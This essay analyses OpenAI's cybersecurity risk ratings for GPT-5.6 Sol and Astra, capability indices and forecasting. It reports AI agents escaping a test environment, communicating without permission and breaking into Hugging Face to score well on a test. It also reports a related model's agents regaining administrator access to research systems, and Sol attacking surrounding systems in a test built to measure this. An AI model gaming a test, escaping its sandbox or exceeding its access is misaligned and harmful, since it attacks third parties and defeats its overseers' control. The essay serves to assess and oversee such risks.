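OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable. It rated all three "High" for cybersecurity. According to the system card, it ruled out "Critical" because Sol, given a large computing budget to look for flaws in widely used, well-defended programs, found credible leads but never built a working attack of the most serious kind.

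Two outside testers also found limits. Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges that required finding unknown flaws in current products, and Sol solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. Sol completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in seven of ten tries, but AISI cautioned that real company networks are larger and more complicated.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and called it unprecedented. The company had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face in an attempt to score well on the test.

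They ran as many agents, which are copies of a model that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for the research group METR, and Greenblatt works for another, Redwood Research. Their investigation covered how the agents behaved but not whether the models had reached a given risk level.

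Two models took part. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI trained to be persistent and work in teams, and never planned to release. The other model, Sol, played a smaller part. One Sol agent repeated an attack that other agents had already worked out, but its attempts to get further into the system failed.

Sol's rating at the time was "High". OpenAI later described Astra as the first model it had designated "Critical", so the research model was not designated "Critical" in July either.

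### Did the break-in fit "High" or "Critical"?

OpenAI's definitions leave some room for interpretation:

| Definition | How the break-in fits | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| "High": removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Agents carried out a whole attack on a real company | Very little |
| "Critical", first route: builds attacks on unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, without human help | Agents found and used several unknown flaws without human help | They attacked few systems, and it is unclear whether the flaws covered every level of severity |
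| "Critical", second route: devises and carries out a novel attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Agents picked the target and worked out the attack themselves | The definition doesn't say how novel an attack must be, or whether hundreds of cooperating agents count as one model |

Several critics thought the models had crossed the upper threshold. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*) that this was the plain reading of the framework. Johnson conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" leaves room for dispute, because OpenAI could argue that a model must also find a more serious class of flaw. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the break-in fell short of "Critical", OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. OpenAI did not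 answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

On 28 July, OpenAI promised to submit its findings to its safety committees for review under the framework. It still treated the updated Sol it released in August as "High".

That rating is defensible for Sol, which played a secondary part in the attack and ranks well below Astra on the other evidence. It is much harder to defend for the research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of the second route. No person chose the target or directed the attack.

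On the public evidence, the research model had probably reached "Critical" before OpenAI applied the label to anything. The definition seems to have been set at roughly the right level, since it describes what happened quite well, but OpenAI was late in deciding to apply it to a model it was running only inside the company.

That delay mattered because, according to Nolan, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI shut down the research model only after the break-in. It has also acknowledged that before the incident it monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every test in which models used tools.

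In February, critics argued that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against a model acting against its developers' intentions, which they said the "High" label on GPT-5.3-Codex required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do so. The agents in July worked for days, which shows that this condition could be met within months, in a setting where the safeguards were missing. They used different models, so this doesn't prove OpenAI wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

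### Why the tests gave a lower answer

Epoch AI argues that the capability should not have surprised anyone. Several independent benchmarks had shown that leading models could find unknown flaws and combine them into attacks on realistic systems. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, Sol and Anthropic's Mythos models were far above the earlier trend. Epoch AI made this argument with hindsight, the day after OpenAI's announcement, but the test results it cites were already available.

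From February to August, OpenAI gave the same "High" label to GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and all three versions of GPT-5.6. Someone who followed only the labels would not have known that Sol completed AISI's simulated attack far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The test results are also weaker evidence against a dangerous ability than they appear. Irregular recorded no successes on the nine hardest challenges, which is consistent with a true success rate as high as 34%.

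Cooperation widens the gap further. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of getting past some barrier, so that ten tries in a test would usually all fail. If 700 agents try independently and share what they find, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%, and then all of them can use the result. Real agents are less independent, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Still, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone.

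Other organisations have started to categorise such events directly. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its own loss-of-control scale. IST's scale is based on what a model did, while OpenAI's is based on what a model can do, so a serious incident on IST's scale does not by itself determine the model's level on OpenAI's.

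### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI took 25 days, from 7 August to 1 September, to gather more evidence and move Astra from "cannot rule out" to "Critical". Astra scored 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this test while using much less compute, and it also found and exploited two unreported flaws. Specialists then tested it on a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks on them.

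In AISI's hardest simulation, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none, which supports the distinction between the two labels. This is the best evidence so far on whether "Critical" separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, but it involves only one pair of models from one company.

"Cannot rule out" is harder to score because it is compatible with any result. For Astra, a firm "Critical" label followed within a month. Anthropic and OpenAI used similar wording for biology in 2025, and Anthropic's label was still provisional more than a year later. A record of how often provisional labels become firm would help readers interpret new ones, but only if the companies used the phrase consistently.

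OpenAI may also have had an earlier clue. On 19 July, 19 days before the company announced its doubts about Astra, agents running a different unreleased model regained administrator access to part of its own research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, that model belonged to the same family as Astra but had different later training. Astra took no part in that activity or in the Hugging Face break-in, but an incident involving a closely related model is a good reason to test a model sooner.

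Counting attacks carried out with Astra won't show whether the "Critical" label was accurate, because OpenAI took precautions that could prevent such attacks. It paused some of the model's training for two weeks after the break-in and delayed a larger training run for future versions until 28 August. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It also trained the model to refuse more requests. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%.

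The label and the break-in also changed the model's own behaviour. OpenAI built a test, modelled on the break-in, that gives a model a very hard task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra, released on 3 September, was therefore more capable than Sol but less inclined to cause this kind of incident, at least in OpenAI's tests. If Astra's first year passes without a serious attack, that will be evidence about the safeguards and the training as much as about the label.

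### Index scores and paid work

A capability index is easier to check than a label like "Critical" because people use the scored models for ordinary work every day. Two comparisons from 2026 show that models with equal index scores can differ a lot in how useful they are.

In November, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's index, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher.

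Treating the grades as success rates gives odds of success of about 1.9 to 1 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.6 to 1 for Fable 5.2. By the rule of thumb that five index points double the odds, that gap should equal more than six points on the index, about as wide as a typical error range for a single model. The conversion is rough, since a grade of 65% for partly good work differs from succeeding 65% of the time, and one organisation's tasks may happen to suit one model.

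The other comparison uses a larger sample. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Decoder reports a total of 240 projects worth $144,000, an average of $600 each.

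| Date | Model | Share of projects at professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent when the index began | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. In the July results, Fable 5 matched the professionals on about 39 of the 240 projects and GPT-5.5 did so on about 15, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Yet Epoch AI's index put Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro less than one point apart. If the RLI team tested standard GPT-5.5 rather than Pro, that would explain part of the gap in the July results.

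Part of the explanation is that the two indices cover different work. Epoch AI's leans towards programming and mathematics, while the RLI leaves out most programming and includes a lot of visual work. When *Remote Labor Index* introduced the test, the best agent scored near the bottom of the scale, even though leading models were already doing well on research benchmarks.

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on tests like RLI to go along with real usefulness. But they conclude that a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee also has to work out what the client wants, deal with changes and notice when the plan is wrong.

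An index can show that models are improving without showing whether a given model has crossed the threshold for a risk category. Two models with the same index score could differ in whether they could replace Anthropic's research staff, and neither the index nor the RLI tests the work those staff do.

### Forecasts of when a line would be crossed

Forecasts with dates are often no easier to score than labels, and the forecasts about biology show why. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month, described an AI appearing in late 2025 that could offer substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons.

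By late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched on protections for roughly this ability. Both forecasts were about right if a precautionary label counts as crossing the threshold, but they remain unresolved if crossing it requires proof that a novice could succeed. The forecasters had not settled on either definition.

Trends in test results allow a clearer check. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a METR time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the best models' horizons had been doubling about every four months. Extending that trend gives about 7.7 hours for March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that month, putting it at least four months ahead of the trend.

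Hacking ability also rose above its earlier trend when Mythos and Sol appeared. In both cases, extending the earlier trend would have given too late a date for reaching a threshold. These two errors are weak evidence that such forecasts are generally too late, especially since both involve the same few models.

One can use the METR trend to estimate when AI would reach a more dangerous biological threshold, at which it helps experts develop new threats. Suppose this requires an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert eight hours. The task length at which models succeed 80% of the time has usually been about a quarter of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time, so the model would need a 50% chance on 32-hour tasks. On the trend as it stood in August 2025, that would happen around the end of 2026.

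In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this line, but it restricted the relevant abilities anyway. The forecast therefore looks about right if judged by the restrictions, and early if judged by Anthropic's conclusion. The assumption that eight-hour tasks represent this ability is weak, because METR's tasks mostly involve software.

Forecasters could avoid some of this ambiguity by choosing events that don't depend on a company's judgment. The forecast "OpenAI will call a model 'Critical' by the end of 2026" had a clear answer, but that answer depended largely on how cautious OpenAI chose to be. A forecast such as "A model will finish AISI's hardest simulation in at least half of ten runs by the end of 2026" would have tested a prediction about the models' abilities.
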